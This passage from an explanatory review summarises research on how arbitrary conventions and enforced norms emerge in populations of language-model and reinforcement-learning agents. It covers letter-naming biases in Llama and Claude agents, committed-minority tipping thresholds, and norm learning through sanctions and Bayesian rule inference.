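The bias develops within a few encounters. After its first encounter, a Llama 3.1 agent almost always kept its letter if it had matched its partner's and changed it otherwise. This rule, called win-stay, lose-shift, also helped two Q-learners cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. It treats both letters alike, so the agents still showed no significant preference in the second encounter.

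In the third encounter, the agents favoured M. An agent that first chose Q and met M, then chose M and met Q, chose M next with a probability of 55%. If the letters were interchangeable to the agents, one with the opposite history, M against Q and then Q against M, would choose M 45% of the time. It chose M 85% of the time. Averaged over the most likely histories, the chance of choosing M was now 56%. Later agents therefore met M more often, matched on it more often and kept it. A small preference is also enough to decide the winner in the classic naming game.

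Ashery and colleagues conclude that the bias can't easily be deduced from agents in isolation. That is true of tests with an empty memory, but the 85% measures how an individual agent responds to a given history. Testing a single agent with many different histories could therefore reveal the bias. Predicting the winner would also require knowing which histories occur in a population. For instance, the Llama 3.1 agents' choices in the second encounter leaned very slightly towards Q.

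Fine-tuning doesn't seem to cause the effect. A version of Llama 3.1 without fine-tuning chose each of two random six-character strings about equally often at first, but by the second encounter it chose one of them 63% of the time. Biased conventions also appeared when Ashery and colleagues reworded the prompt for Llama 3 and used random strings as names, so the bias doesn't depend on familiar letters.

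### How many committed agents it takes

In the tests with committed agents, every ordinary agent began with a memory full of successful matches on one letter. The committed agents always chose the other letter and could not argue for it, so any success they had came from repeating it.

Claude's threshold of 21% is close to the 25% found in people. It was the same for both letters, which fits Claude's weak preference between them. For the Llama models, the threshold depended heavily on the letter. Llama 3.1 populations that started with Q switched to M without any committed agents, so Q was never a stable convention for them. Llama 2 populations needed 16 committed agents out of 24 to overturn M, which is a two-thirds majority rather than a minority.

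The thresholds aren't fully comparable across models. The Llama 3 populations had 48 agents that remembered only three encounters, and each result comes from three runs instead of ten. If the agents behave at all like the learners in the calculation above, a shorter memory would make them easier to convert. For the other models, Ashery and colleagues counted only switches that happened within 30 population rounds, so a smaller minority might have succeeded with more time.

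All four models are now old. Ashery and colleagues also didn't mix agents running on different models, though they suggest this as future work. Since the preferred letters varied between models, such a population might contain groups that tend towards different conventions.

### Movement, memory and time

*Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (Shymanski, Springer and Sen, 2026) shows the importance of time. Its ordinary agents stay in one place on a lattice or another network and adopt whichever of two conventions has been more common among their neighbours, counting the current step and a number of remembered ones. If there is a tie, they keep their current convention. Committed agents never change their convention, but at each step they may swap places with a neighbour.

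When the committed agents could not move, they had to make up about 25% of the population to succeed. Even a little movement lowered this threshold by about a factor of ten. This is because an agent with four neighbours and no memory switches only if at least three of them use the new convention. Committed agents that are spread out and can't move rarely surround anyone like this. If they move, they eventually surround an agent by chance, and that agent then helps convert its neighbours. Converted agents sometimes switch back when the committed agents move on, but the committed agents never switch, so they can keep trying.

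In many settings the new convention always won if the simulation ran long enough. The threshold therefore depends on when the experimenter stops and is not a fixed property of a population. Across 432 combinations of settings, more movement and longer runs lowered the threshold most. Longer memory raised it somewhat, and population size made almost no difference.

Shymanski and colleagues therefore also measured the time until everyone had switched, using more than 350,000 runs with 225 agents. In their fitted equation, this time is roughly proportional to 1/f^1.52, where f is the committed share. Doubling this share cuts the time to about a third. Memory slows the change, but each additional remembered step has less effect than the one before. More connections between agents usually speed up the change, except when committed agents are scarce and memories are long, because an agent then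 sees and remembers too many neighbours that use the old convention.

These agents follow a fixed rule and earn no payoffs, so the study shows the effects of copying the local majority but not how learning agents would behave. Shymanski and colleagues prefer such simple agents to language models, which they consider too inconsistent for social simulation so far. Also, only the committed agents can move in their model. If ordinary agents moved too, they might break up clusters of converts or carry the new convention further. The study doesn't test which effect would be larger.

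### From a convention to an enforced norm

A convention can restrain agents even when they have some reason to exploit each other. *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* (Puelma Touzel, 2026) treats a norm as a pair of beliefs about what an agent should do and what others will do. Its main example is a game of chicken between two drivers at a junction. Suppose each earns 3 if both stop and 0 if both go. If only one goes, that driver earns 4 and the other earns 1. A traffic light shows one driver red and the other green. A driver who sees red and expects the other to go does better by stopping, which earns 1 instead of 0. A driver who sees green and expects the other to stop does better by going, which earns 4 instead of 3. Neither gains by ignoring the light, so nobody has to enforce it.

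Both drivers would earn more on average if the light sometimes showed red to both, since they would then earn 3 each instead of 4 and 1. But this also makes running a red light more tempting. If a driver sees red and the other driver also has red with probability q, stopping earns 3q + (1 − q) = 1 + 2q and going earns 4q, so going is better once q exceeds 1/2. In the prisoner's dilemma, no signal can sustain cooperation in a single round, because defecting earns more whatever the other player does. Agents then need enforcement to cooperate, and learning agents have to discover both which acts others punish and when to punish.

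In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions in decentralized multi-agent settings* (Vinitsky and colleagues, 2023), every agent could see all acts of punishment in the population but otherwise learned on its own. Each agent used these punishments to train a classifier that predicted whether the group would approve or disapprove of a given behaviour, and had a built-in motive to punish in line with that prediction. Populations of these agents developed shared norms, which under some conditions helped them achieve better collective outcomes.

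The built-in motive turns punishment into a matching game, because an agent gains by disapproving of whatever the others disapprove of. This gives agents a reason to punish, but it doesn't ensure that the group punishes the right things. As with the letters, early accidents could determine which behaviour becomes taboo.

An arbitrary taboo can help agents learn to follow a useful one. Köster and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, trained agents to forage for berries, one kind of which was poisonous. The poison took effect only after a delay, so agents found it hard to learn what had harmed them. They got better at avoiding the poisonous berry when it was taboo and other agents punished them for eating it, because the punishment came much sooner than the poison's effect. They did better still when a second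 taboo covered a harmless berry. That rule was useful only because it gave agents more practice in enforcing rules, and agents learned to comply only after others had learned to punish. The experiment shows how a population can learn to uphold rules but not how it would choose them, because the researchers chose the taboos and rewarded agents for enforcing them.

Agents can also learn norms without being punished. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) give agents a list of possible rules, such as "don't take apples from another agent's territory" or "pay the cleaner within 30 steps". Each agent assumes that the others share some set of rules and infers those rules from their behaviour. Suppose a newcomer thinks there is a 10% chance that the rule about apples exists. It expects an agent to pass up an apple in another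 agent's territory 95% of the time if the rule exists and 20% of the time if it does not. Each time it sees an agent do so, it multiplies the odds that the rule exists by 0.95/0.20 = 4.75. After three such observations, its estimate has risen from 10% to 92%.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan report that this takes orders of magnitude less experience than learning from punishment by trial and error. The norms survived as newcomers replaced experienced agents, and groups whose members started with different beliefs could converge on shared rules. But the agents follow a rule they believe in partly because the designers made them worse off if they break it. The results therefore explain how newcomers can learn a norm quickly, but not why a purely selfish agent would obey it.

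All these results come from experiments in which researchers chose the agents, the rewards and who could observe whom. Evidence from the field is harder to interpret. If hundreds of deployed AI agents began to behave in the same way, they might have followed each other, or they might have responded alike to the same situation, as agents built on the same model might well do. Counting the agents wouldn't show which had happened. To find out, researchers would need to run the same agents with and without contact with each other.
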